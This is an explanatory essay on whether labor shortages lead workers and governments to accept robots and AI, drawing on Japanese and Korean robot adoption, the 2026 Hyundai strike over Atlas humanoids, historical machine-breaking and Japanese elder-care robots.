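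Japanese autoworkers seem to have accepted robots because they had a promise about their own jobs, which they obtained when labor wasn't scarce. Japan still had plenty of spare labor in 1955, and in 1983 it had more job applicants than openings. This timing doesn't fit well with the view that labor shortages lead workers to accept robots.

Cheap capital also helped, because households saved a lot and banks gave manufacturers long-term loans. But it can't have been enough by itself, since the number of robots in Japan was falling around 2000, when borrowing cost almost nothing.

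Immigration policy probably mattered most at the beginning. West Germany responded to its own postwar labor shortage by recruiting abroad, and by 1973 it had about 2.6 million foreign workers. Japan admitted very few, so a Japanese car plant in 1970 was less able than a German one to hire foreign workers instead of buying welding robots. This may have given Japan a head start, but Germany has since caught up, with 449 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024 compared with Japan's 446.

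### Do the Japanese just like robots?

Many writers attribute Japan's use of robots to its culture. They point to Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of postwar comics, and to Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. They contrast these with Frankenstein and the Terminator, which Western audiences grew up with. Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) has good anecdotes for this view, describing how factory workers named robots after pop singers and how some companies welcomed new machines with Shinto ceremonies.

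Researchers who measured attitudes found a much smaller difference. For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries on how negatively they felt about interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and robots with emotions. The Americans were the most positive, the Mexicans were the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

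*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at a Japanese university with staff at an American one. Because people may give the answers they think are expected, the study added a test of automatic associations, which measures how quickly people pair words and pictures. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, yet both groups more readily associated pleasant things with humans than with robots, and weapons with robots than with humans. The paper concluded that something other than attitudes, such as economic structure or government policy, better explains why Japan adopted so many robots.

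Neither study used a representative sample. Bartneck and colleagues recruited about half of their participants through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and the other study surveyed university staff, who aren't typical of the population in any country. Both studies were also done more than twenty years after the boom began, so they can't show what Nissan welders thought in 1981. There is a separate reason to doubt that religion and comics explain Japan's use of robots, because they changed little between 1985 and 2010, while the number of robots rose steeply and then fell. Managers also choose which factory robots to buy, and they can buy them without liking them.

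Culture could still have made the arrival of robots more pleasant. It is a weak explanation for the number that firms bought.

### South Korea: robots without trust

South Korea now has more robots per factory worker than any other country, but its history of labor relations is almost the opposite of Japan's. In the summer of 1987, as the military-backed government gave way to demands for free elections, workers went on strike at more than 3,000 workplaces. Manufacturing wages then rose by about a fifth a year for three years. The new unions were strong in the big car and shipbuilding plants, and many of them saw management as an enemy.

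South Korean employers automated because labor had suddenly become expensive and because workers could stop the production line. *Unpacking the black box of a Korean big fast follower* (Jo, Jeong and Kim, 2016) describes a production system at Hyundai in which engineers made the important decisions and used automation to rely less on shop-floor workers' skill. Nissan had bought robots with its union's agreement, while Hyundai bought them partly because it couldn't count on its union. Both companies ended up with a lot of robots, so a firm's adoption of machines is weak evidence of whether its workers consented. Hyundai and its union were in dispute over robots again in 2026.

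The structure of South Korea's economy also explains much of its robot use. A few conglomerates, such as Hyundai and Samsung, could afford large investments, and they made cars and electronics, the industries that buy the most robots worldwide. A country that specializes in cars and chips will have a high robot density even if its factories are no more automated than similar factories elsewhere.

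South Korea adopted robots before its workforce began to shrink. It had the highest robot density in the world by 2010, and its working-age population kept growing until the late 2010s. Demographics could still explain the robots if firms planned ahead. Korean women have had too few children to replace the population since the early 1980s, so a carmaker planning a factory in 2005 could see the shortage coming. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for this kind of foresight in their comparison of countries. But a Korean employer in 1990 already had reason to want a robot, because he faced a strike and a 20% pay rise.

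More surprisingly, robot installations in Korean factories have shown no upward trend since the workforce peaked. The factories have installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Robot density has still risen by 7% a year, because the factories add more robots than they retire. The federation, an industry body, expects growth in 2027 because of new investment by carmakers.

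### Germany, China and the latest figures

Germany shares some of Japan's features. Its population is ageing, it makes cars and machinery, and its workers have a say in new technology through elected works councils, which have a legal right to be informed and consulted. China shares few of these features but installs more robots than the rest of the world combined. The figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics, and robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

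| Country | Robot density, 2024 | Robots installed, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 1,220 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 449 | under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 446 | 36,219 | −19% |
| United States | 307 | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| China | 166 | 354,000 | +20% |

Robot density depends on how well a country counts its workers, so a revised count alone can change its ranking. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, level with Germany and Japan. A year later the federation ranked China 22nd, though the country had added almost 300,000 robots. The federation had switched to updated Chinese labor statistics, which evidently count many more factory workers. Its world average density also fell, from 162 to 132, while the number of robots grew.

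China began installing robots on a huge scale while it still had hundreds of millions of workers and many young people looking for jobs. Wages in its coastal factories were rising fast, so firms still had reason to compare the cost of robots with the cost of labor. But the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). India, which has one of the youngest populations of any large economy, installed almost 10,500 robots in 2025. That is few for a country of its size, but its installations have grown by 27% a year since 2020. India, China and the United States all bought more robots in 2025, while the three most automated countries in the table bought fewer. One year's difference may only reflect the car market, but industrial policy and growing industries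 can raise robot adoption without a shortage of workers.

### Ten million AI robots

The robots in these statistics mostly repeat programmed movements, but Japan's government now wants machines that can judge situations for themselves. The economy ministry aims to have 10 million AI robots working in 18 fields, including manufacturing and medicine, by the end of 2040, according to TechNews' *因應缺工 日本政府新目標：導入 1,000 萬台 AI 機器人* (2026).

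Japan's target of ten million robots is twice the number of industrial robots worldwide in 2025. To reach it, Japan would have to add about 700,000 a year, almost twenty times as many as its factories installed in 2025. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the target covers fields outside manufacturing and many of the machines may be small and cheap. But the industry federation thinks a major recovery in Japan's ordinary robot market is unlikely in the short to medium term, so reaching the target would require a very sharp change.

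Companies' plans are much smaller. KDDI's 30 billion yen investment would provide 1,000 robots, one ten-thousandth of the total. News On Japan reported that at KDDI's demonstration in October 2026, a humanoid robot heard a request, walked to a shelf, found a package of cookies and picked it up. The robot worked out the steps itself, but fetching cookies isn't a consequential task, and it's uncertain whether such robots will work reliably and cheaply in a real shop.

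Aaj TV's *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots* (2026) reports a May 2026 Reuters survey in which 4% of Japanese companies already used AI robots, 5% planned to and 25% were considering it. The other 66% had no plans to. Only 220 of the 492 companies contacted replied, so the 4% amounts to about nine firms.

So far AI robots, like the Kawasaki-Unimate, are starting in car factories. Among makers of cars and other transport equipment, 80% were using AI robots or looking into them, while 94% of wholesalers had no plans to use them. Of the firms with any interest, 71% wanted the robots for manufacturing and 11% for dealing with customers. Carmakers have engineers, capital and fifty years of experience with robots. Shops and hospitals may need staff more urgently, but they have none of that experience.

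### How many people use AI at work?

AI software has spread differently. In August 2026 the BBC reported that only 8.4% of Japanese workers used AI in their jobs, according to Bangkokbiznews' *บริษัทญี่ปุ่นยังไม่กล้าให้ AI ทำงานแทนคน* (2026). The figure came from the OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace*, published in late 2025, which took it from a JILPT survey of 22,000 workers conducted in May and June 2024. It was therefore more than two years old when the BBC used it, a long time for this technology.

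South Korea's equivalent figure looks eight times as high. *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 employed people in August and September 2026 and found that 66.5% used generative AI for work, up from 51.8% a year earlier. The bank compared this with 43% in the United States and 31.5% in Germany, according to Prokerala's *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited* (2026), though those two figures come from separate research.

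Most of the eightfold gap comes from comparing a 2024 survey with a 2026 one. Microsoft uses the same method to estimate AI use in all countries. For the second quarter of 2026, it estimated that 40.6% of working-age people used AI in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan (ifeng, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). South Korea's share is 1.6 times Japan's, and Japan's is above the world average of 18.8%. The shares are highest in the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (64.3%), two rich countries that fill many of their jobs with migrants.

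Surveys of Japanese firms show higher rates of AI use than surveys of workers. In March 2026 the research company Teikoku Databank found that 34.5% of 10,312 businesses used generative AI, including 63.6% of those with more than 1,000 employees, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Japan's finance ministry puts the share of companies using AI at 75%, up from 11% five years earlier, according to Bangkokbiznews. A company can count as a user even if only a few of its employees use AI, so these figures don't contradict a low rate among workers.

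Japan seems to be behind in using AI, even after allowing for the old data. The OECD reported that 17.8% of Japanese employees in finance and insurance used AI in 2024, compared with an average of 42.4% in seven other rich countries in 2022. In another OECD survey, 40% of Japanese managers worked for a company with software that helps to direct, monitor or evaluate employees, compared with 90% in the United States. The second comparison is more relevant to AI autonomy, because such software can affect someone's job.

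### AI is rarest where workers are scarcest

JILPT also asked workers how well staffed their company was, which let the OECD test whether workers in short-staffed companies were more likely to use AI. The OECD adjusted for occupation, industry, region, company size and pay. Compared with workers in companies with the right number of staff, those in companies with a mild shortage were 1.5 percentage points more likely to use AI, while those in companies with a severe shortage showed no significant difference. Workers in companies with a mild excess of staff were 2.5 points more likely to use it.

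If scarcity drove the use of AI, the severe shortages should have had the largest effect, and the excess of workers should have had none or a negative one. The OECD warned that it couldn't determine cause and effect. AI might have turned some severe shortages into mild ones, or created the excess. The OECD also suggested that a company desperately short of people may have nobody free to set up a new system. Similarly, its researchers found that people who work 60 hours or more a week were no more likely to use AI than part-timers, perhaps because they have no time to learn.

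So far, AI software in Japan has spread mainly among office workers, whom the economy ministry expects to be in surplus, and much less in jobs that are short of workers. In 2024, 38% of managers of IT services and 31% of finance professionals used AI, compared with 2.7% of truck and bus drivers, 2.1% of construction and mining laborers, and 1.2% of personal care workers in health services. The obvious reason is that chatbots can help with desk work, such as drafting reports, but can't do physical work, such as lifting patients. The regional figures are similar. Tokyo had the highest rate of AI use of any prefecture, 13.8%, and is the only one that Recruit Works expects to have enough workers in 2040. AI robots might eventually bring the technology to more of the jobs and regions that are short of workers.

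The OECD proposed another reason why Japanese firms were slow to adopt AI. Starting in the 1990s, computers made much specialized office work routine, and firms gave that work to part-time and temporary employees because they were cheap. Such non-regular workers rose from 24.2% of employees in 2000 to 34.8% in 2024. As the theory predicts, cheap labor discouraged automation, even though Japan was short of workers. It also left firms with less experience with software. In a survey that the OECD cites, 62.4% of Japanese companies named a lack of people with AI skills as an obstacle to using AI, so a shortage of these workers can keep firms from using AI to relieve other labor shortages.

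Lifetime employment and consultation protected regular workers and made it easier to introduce robots, but these protections now cover fewer people. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of AI while ensuring the safety and trustworthiness* reports that non-regular employees and older workers were less likely to receive training in AI or have a say when their employer introduced new technology. Older workers also trusted their company less to use only safe AI.

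South Korea's lead over Japan in AI use probably comes from workers adopting it on their own. Of those who use AI for work, 28.4% pay for a subscription themselves, at an average of 49,000 won (about $36) a month. OECD figures cited by the German political foundation FES show that only 28% of Korean firms with ten or more employees used AI, though this was the highest rate in the OECD. If these figures are roughly comparable, Korean workers didn't wait for their employers to adopt AI. South Korea's population is also younger than Japan's, so if ageing explained the difference, Japan would be ahead.

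Koreans use AI heavily, but more for secondary tasks than for core ones, as Seoul Shinmun's *AI 확산, 일은 빨라졌는데 성과는 안 늘었다* (2026) reported. AI saved them 9.2% of their working time, but the correlation between time saved and the amount of work done was only 0.08. High use doesn't mean that Koreans have handed over important decisions, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then corrects it is still supervising every step.

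Japanese firms appear even more reluctant to let AI act alone. Austin Xu, a co-founder of the American startup Kuse, told the BBC that some of them would rather leave a post vacant than give it to AI, particularly if the job involves customers. Xu sells AI to these companies and has an interest in describing them as timid, but other evidence also suggests reluctance. In a survey by the company AI inside, 184 of 218 people who had introduced generative AI at large Japanese firms had concerns, most commonly that it produces false information. An office worker in the same BBC report said that systems able to handle several steps independently were "virtually unheard of" in Japan compared with the United States. Her own employer had just begun to introduce them.

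One early user is OPTI, a Tokyo tax advisory firm where an AI agent from Kuse called Junior does tax research and drafts messages to clients. OPTI's chief executive, Akira Fuchigami, said that the firm treats Junior "like a new employee", limiting what it can access and supervising its work until the firm trusts it, according to Japan Today's *Japan becomes a testing ground for AI employees*. Douglas Watt, a business strategist in Tokyo, told the same outlet that risk aversion is a bigger obstacle than the law. But he added that Japanese law still holds a business responsible for its AI's mistakes, and that AI suppliers generally don't cover the loss.

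## Do workers resist machines less when workers are scarce?

During a labor shortage, workers lose less when a machine takes their job, because other employers are hiring. But they are also harder to replace, so a strike costs the company more. Fink predicted that replacing people would be easier in countries with shrinking populations, but he accounted for only the first effect.

### Loss and leverage

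What a displaced worker loses is roughly the pay gap between the old job and the next-best one, multiplied by the number of years the gap lasts. Before fighting to keep the job, the worker has to weigh this loss against the chance of winning. If a strike raises the chance of keeping the job by p, it is worth joining when

p × pay gap × years > cost of striking

Suppose a strike costs each worker $2,000 in lost wages. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

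| Worker | Yearly pay gap | Years | Total loss | Increase in chance of keeping the job | Expected gain from striking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary job, labor surplus | $15,000 | 4 | $60,000 | 2% | $1,200 |
| Ordinary job, labor shortage | $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 | 20% | $800 |
| Unusually well-paid job, labor shortage | $35,000 | 10 | $350,000 | 20% | $70,000 |

Neither of the workers in ordinary jobs would gain enough from a strike to make it worthwhile. During a surplus, the worker has a lot to lose, but the employer can easily hire someone else, which leaves the worker little power. The worker does have power during a shortage, but little reason to use it. The worker with the unusually good job has both power and a reason to use it, even though the country is short of labor.

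People also resist machines out of pride or a sense of unfairness, which the formula leaves out. A worker who won't gain from a strike may still riot or vote for a politician who promises to ban the machine. But the formula gives a testable prediction that resistance should depend more on how good a worker's next-best job is than on whether the country as a whole is short of workers.

### English farm workers in 1830

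The best historical test comes from southern England, which had a large labor surplus in the early nineteenth century. Farm laborers there spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from its stalks by hand. Threshing machines took away this work in the season when other work was scarcest. From the summer of 1830, laborers smashed the machines, burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Historians have counted about 3,000 incidents.

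Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied these riots in *Rage against the Machines* (2020). No one had kept a register of threshing machines, so they searched regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, often for the sale of a farm's equipment. They then matched the machines to parishes and compared these with records of the unrest. Riots were about twice as common in parishes where they found a machine.

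Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already prone to unrest, so Caprettini and Voth also used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop for which the early machines worked best, and parishes with more heavy soil adopted more machines. Parishes predicted to have more machines because of their soil also had more riots. This supports the view that the machines caused riots, provided that wheat-growing parishes weren't more prone to riot for some other reason, such as longer spells of winter unemployment.

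Threshing machines led to less rioting in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. They led to more rioting where enclosure, the conversion of shared land into private farms, had already made laborers poorer. Because the machine was the same in all these places, this is good evidence that workers are more willing to put up with machines when the other jobs open to them are better.

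Workers who are easy to replace can still make a machine too risky to buy. In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm laborers broke threshing machines because they had almost no power to strike in winter. The courts hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale afterwards.

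### Drivers in India and China

India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has opposed driverless cars on workers' behalf. He said in 2017 that he wouldn't allow them in a country with unemployment, and in December 2023 he refused again, saying they would take drivers' jobs. Although his promises weren't law, they are the clearest case of a labor surplus making a government less willing to permit autonomous machines.

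Gadkari has also said that India is short of about 2.2 million trained drivers, and his ministry responded by funding driving schools. With so many people looking for work, India could treat the shortage as a training problem, but Japan has fewer people to train.

Indian officials are less hostile to AI in general. They want the technology, but they expect employers to justify it by the jobs it creates. In its Economic Survey of July 2024, the finance ministry estimated that the economy needed almost 8 million new jobs a year outside farming until 2030. In its next survey, in January 2025, it warned companies that if they brought in AI without regard for jobs, the public would demand government intervention. NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, was more hopeful that October, when it estimated that AI could create up to 4 million jobs in five years if India trained people for them.

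China's population is shrinking, but many of its people lack good jobs. Driving for a ride-hailing app had become a common fallback for people who lost other work, and by 2024 the country had about 7 million licensed ride-hailing drivers. When the technology company Baidu expanded its driverless taxi service in Wuhan that summer, a local taxi company complained in a petition to the city's transport authorities that the robotaxis were taking work from people at the bottom. Many people online sided with the drivers. The drivers had a lot to lose because driving was already their fallback.

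The complaints didn't stop Baidu, which reported about 3.1 million fully driverless rides across all its cities in the third quarter of 2025. This doesn't mean drivers came to accept driverless cars. Chinese workers can't form independent unions, so an absence of strikes is weak evidence of what they think.

Chinese tribunals have given individual employees more protection. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities published the case of a worker who collected map data and was dismissed when his employer automated the task. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but they held that adopting AI did not qualify because it was the company's own business decision. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case publicized in spring 2026, in which a company dismissed a man who refused a large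 pay cut after AI took over part of his work. Firms can still use AI under these rulings, but dismissing the workers it replaces becomes more expensive.

China's cabinet has since turned this into a general policy. On October 16, 2026, it told employers to introduce AI first in jobs with labor shortages or hazardous conditions, and to give workers notice and help with changing jobs before any large deployment, according to EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026). This supports part of the popular claim, since the Chinese government seems more comfortable with AI where workers are scarce. But the policy distinguishes between occupations, so a country's overall birth rate is a poor guide to where it will welcome machines.

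### Hyundai's workers and the humanoid robot

South Korea is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that workers resist machines less when labor is scarce. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group showed Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a technology fair in Las Vegas. It planned to start using Atlas in 2028 at its electric car plant in Georgia, first to sort parts and later to assemble cars. Jang Jaehoon, the group's vice chairman, promised that the robots would do dangerous and repetitive jobs and create new kinds of work.

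The union at Hyundai Motor replied on January 22 that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement. It called the robots a way to cut labor costs and predicted "a huge employment shock", as The Korea Times (2026) reported. The union was also worried about Hyundai's plan to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028, which it saw as an attempt to move production out of South Korea.

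The union argued that three workers on 100 million won a year cost 300 million won, while a robot costs only maintenance after the purchase. The Asia Business Daily (2026) cited a financial-industry estimate that Atlas would cost about 200 million won ($130,000), and The Korea Times put maintenance at up to 14 million won a year. If a robot lasted only five years, it would cost about 54 million won a year, a little over half the cost of one worker. That assumes the robot does as much work as a person, which Hyundai has yet to show on a real production line.

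#### From the strike vote to the deal

Talks began on May 6. The union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. On June 24, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure as 92%, presumably because it counts only the members who voted, and describes the union as demanding a veto over robots.

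Hyundai workers in South Korea began striking on July 13, when they left their shifts two hours early. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) repeated The Wall Street Journal's description of the stoppage as the car industry's first over humanoid robots. Hyundai refused to make up the lost wages. On August 21, the union held its first full-day strike in ten years.

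The two sides reached a tentative deal early on August 25. By then each worker had struck for 60 hours, disrupting the two daily shifts for a combined 120 hours. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reported industry estimates that Hyundai had lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales.

The table below lists the main terms reported by The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) and other outlets.

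| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots and AI | No robots without its agreement; guaranteed employment | Information about new technology and a joint response to changes in the industry |
| Retirement age | 65 instead of 60 | 65, but only if the law changes |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won ($72) more |
| Yearly bonus | 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
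| Fixed monthly wages | Overtime and night pay turned into salary | Further discussion |
| New production workers | – | 500, in 2027 and 2028 |

The union didn't get its veto. It accepted that Hyundai needs robots to stay competitive, and in return Hyundai promised to keep it informed. Hyundai also promised to discuss employment when it starts new businesses, according to Reuters, which saw the agreement (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). A promise to discuss jobs is much weaker than Nissan's 1983 promise not to dismiss anyone because of new technology.

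The 500 new jobs were the most concrete protection. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, described the deal as a trade in which the company got room to automate and the workers got job security. That security is modest compared with the nearly 10,000 jobs Hyundai had cut over the previous decade, a figure from the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is hostile to the deal.

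Members ratified the agreement on August 31. According to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026), 61.55% of the 31,166 who voted approved it. Because more than 8,000 members didn't vote, slightly less than half of the union voted in favor.

#### Was the strike about robots or pay?

In July, Hyundai said the union's demands were about pay, bonuses and the retirement age, and that robots in South Korean plants were "not part of the current labor-management discussions", according to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks With*. Hyundai had an obvious interest in saying this, since it was promoting its Atlas robot to investors and had announced no date for using it in South Korea.

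Independent evidence points to pay as the main cause. The same union had held partial strikes in 2025, before Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas. *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Samsung Electronics then agreed to bonuses of about $400,000 for some employees, and unions in other industries began asking for a share of profits too. 헤럴드경제's list of the issues that had held up the Hyundai talks included pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but not robots.

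The settlement also suggests that keeping robots out was not the union's top priority. If it had been, the union would presumably have kept demanding a veto. Instead it accepted terms on robots that required very little of Hyundai, in a deal it valued at 40.84 million won ($30,000) per member.

But some of the pay demands were also about robots. Hyundai's production workers earn overtime and night-shift allowances based on their hours, so a robot that takes over the night shift cuts their income even if nobody loses a job. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, explained that the union's proposal for fixed monthly wages would protect them from this. A later retirement age might also help workers stay in their jobs while the factories change. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, reported that physical AI and robotics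 were among the key issues that had delayed a deal.

Pay was probably the main reason the strikes lasted so long, though some of the union's demands were about robots. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to robots than many headlines suggested. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that workers in a country with a shrinking population don't mind being replaced, because the union objected at least two years before the first robot was due, even though that robot was going to another country.

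None of the union's reported demands concerned who would supervise Atlas or how much it could decide for itself. The dispute is about workers' consent to being replaced, so we can learn little from it about human oversight.

Hyundai has continued with its plan. In September it announced the opening of a center in Georgia where Atlas robots train for factory work, and it expects to use about 25,000 of them at Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide over the next few years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*).

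#### The government narrows the right to strike

On September 3, three days after Hyundai's workers ratified the deal, South Korea's labor ministry issued guidelines that made it harder to strike over robots. A law in force since March 2026 had extended lawful labor disputes to business decisions that affect working conditions. Under the guidelines, a decision to introduce robots or AI doesn't by itself require an employer to bargain (Lim, 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*).

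An employer must bargain once layoffs or transfers are objectively likely, according to 이 (2026) in *정부 “영업이익 N% 성과급, 파업 대상 아니다”…AI 도입·공장 이전도 경영권 인정*. The lawyer 김 (2026), in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, gave the example of a factory that brings in AI and then moves from three shifts to two. The union can insist on bargaining over the shift change but not over the AI. A vague fear of job losses isn't enough to require bargaining.

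The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still side with a union. If the courts do follow them, South Korean workers will have less power to keep robots out, but still some power over what happens to workers afterwards. The ministry's rule doesn't mention worker scarcity.

### Why it happened in a shrinking country

South Korea is running short of workers, mostly in small factories, farms and care homes, where pay is low and the work is hard. Hyundai isn't short of workers: when it advertised 400 production jobs in 2023, its first such hiring in a decade, so many people tried to apply that its recruitment website jammed on the first day.

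Economists call this a dual labor market. One part consists of secure jobs at large firms and in government, often with a strong union. The other consists of jobs at small firms and on temporary contracts, and workers rarely move from the second part to the first. According to the national statistics office, employees of large companies earned an average of 5.93 million won a month in 2023, while those at small and medium-sized companies earned 2.98 million. The Korea Development Institute, a state research body, found that companies with at least 250 employees provided only 14% of South Korean jobs in 2021, the lowest share in the OECD, compared with 41% in Germany.

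By these numbers, the average pay gap between large and small firms is about 35 million won a year, so a Hyundai worker who had to move to a small firm would lose about 350 million won ($250,000) over ten years. Striking for 60 hours costs a worker on 100 million won a year about 3 million won in wages. The strike is therefore worth joining if it raises the worker's chance of keeping the job by one percentage point, even without a pay rise. Hyundai pays better than most large firms, so the true gap is probably larger.

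Hyundai's workers also get little of their power from the labor shortage. About half of the company's cars come from South Korea, according to Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First* (2026). A stoppage at one stage of an assembly line soon halts the rest. South Korean law also forbids employers to hire replacements during a lawful strike, so the union would have much of this power even if many welders were unemployed.

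#### Young people outside the gates

In a paper published in October 2025, Bank of Korea economists studied a group with far less power, people aged 15 to 29. The number of jobs they held fell by 211,000 in the three years from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost all of the decline, 208,000 jobs, was in the half of industries most exposed to AI. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, most of them also in the exposed industries.

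The economists suggested that AI can do much of the routine work that firms give to beginners but less of the work that depends on experience. South Korea's shrinking young population would reduce the number of young workers even without AI, but it should do so across all industries, and the losses were concentrated in those exposed to AI. Other causes remain possible, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies after the pandemic.

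Young Koreans looking for a first office job can't strike because nobody has hired them. When firms introduce AI by leaving entry-level posts empty, there may be no dispute, and an outsider could easily mistake that for consent.

The retirement deal could make this division worse. The Bank of Korea estimated in April 2025 that after South Korea raised the minimum retirement age to 60 in 2016, firms employed 0.4 to 1.5 fewer young people for each additional older worker they kept on. Raising the age to 65 would keep experienced welders in the factories longer and ease the labor shortage, but it might also make it harder for young Koreans to get the jobs that Hyundai's union is defending.

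### Dockworkers in America, unions in Japan

If good jobs and a strong bargaining position matter more than demographics, similar disputes should occur in countries whose populations aren't shrinking. One occurred in the United States on October 1, 2024, when about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days, when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides didn't agree on automation until January 2025. Members ratified the contract the next month, with almost 99% voting in favor.

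The dockworkers are more like Hyundai's workers than like other Americans. Many earn well over $100,000 a year, far more than they could make elsewhere without a degree, and a strike at a few ports can hold up much of the country's trade. They won more than Hyundai's union did. Their contract, which runs until 2030, forbids fully automated terminals and equipment and ties new semi-automated machinery to staffing guarantees.

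The union's previous contract defined full automation as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The ban therefore limits AI autonomy directly, since software may do much of a crane's work but a person must stay involved. The dockworkers wanted to protect jobs, and safety was at most a secondary reason, but their dispute kept people in charge of heavy machines without any new law on human oversight.

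Japan's unions have been much quieter. The labor ministry counted more than 5,000 strikes of at least half a day in 1974, when prices were soaring, but only 33 in 2022. Company-based unions and the promise of lifetime employment explain the calm better than the labor shortage does, because strikes were already rare around 2000, when jobs were hard to find. These arrangements kept the loss small for regular workers whether or not labor was scarce.

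Japanese unions have recently used the labor shortage to win higher pay. Average raises in the annual wage talks passed 5% in both 2024 and 2025, the largest in more than thirty years, according to the union federation Rengo. Neither year's talks led to a major dispute over AI.

At least one Japanese union has objected to how an employer used AI to make decisions, even though its members worked in an industry short of skilled people. IBM Japan told employees in 2019 that managers would use the company's Watson system to help set their pay. The union asked what information the system considered and, when the company declined to explain, took the case to Tokyo's labor relations commission. In a settlement in August 2024, IBM Japan agreed to disclose the items the AI considered and to explain how they related to pay. The dispute was about how the AI judged workers rather than about job losses,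 and a labor shortage doesn't address that concern.

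## What happened when robots were brought into elder care?

Care homes are a better test of the claim than car factories, because they are badly short of workers and a machine's mistake there can injure someone. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) report that Japanese care work has about twice as many job openings per applicant as the national average, and an expected shortage of 570,000 workers in 2040. That figure comes from the health ministry and is the difference between the 2.15 million care workers it counted in fiscal 2022 and the 2.72 million it expects Japan to need in fiscal 2040. The actual shortage will depend on how many people join or leave the job.

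Low pay is part of the problem. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. A home can't fund higher wages by charging more for care covered by public insurance, because the government sets the price.

Public insurance also helped to create the shortage, as the anthropologist James Wright explained in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. When Japan introduced the insurance in 2000, many families who had looked after their parents at home turned to paid care. The government seems to have expected the women who had done this work unpaid to take paid jobs as carers, but too few did.

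### What the machines decide

Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses something, makes a decision based on it and acts. Most care robots make only minor decisions. The percentages below come from Eggleston and colleagues' sample of 857 nursing homes. In 2017, 26% of these homes had a robot of some kind.

| Device | What it decides | What a person still does | Homes with one, 2017 |
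| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting aid | Almost nothing | Positions the resident, starts and stops the lift | 7.7% |
| Walking, toilet or bathing aid | How to support a movement | Helps the resident to use it | 5.3% |
| Bed or room sensor | Whether to alert staff | Goes to the room | 14.9% |
| Companion robot | How to respond to a voice or touch | Sets it up and keeps an eye on it | 2.8% |
| Care-plan software | Which services to suggest | Approves or changes the plan | Not counted |

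Even if every care home in Japan had lifting aids and companion robots, we would learn little about whether people will let AI make consequential decisions. A home that buys a lifting aid accepts a machine with hardly any autonomy. A companion robot chooses its own responses, but a poor response seldom does serious harm.

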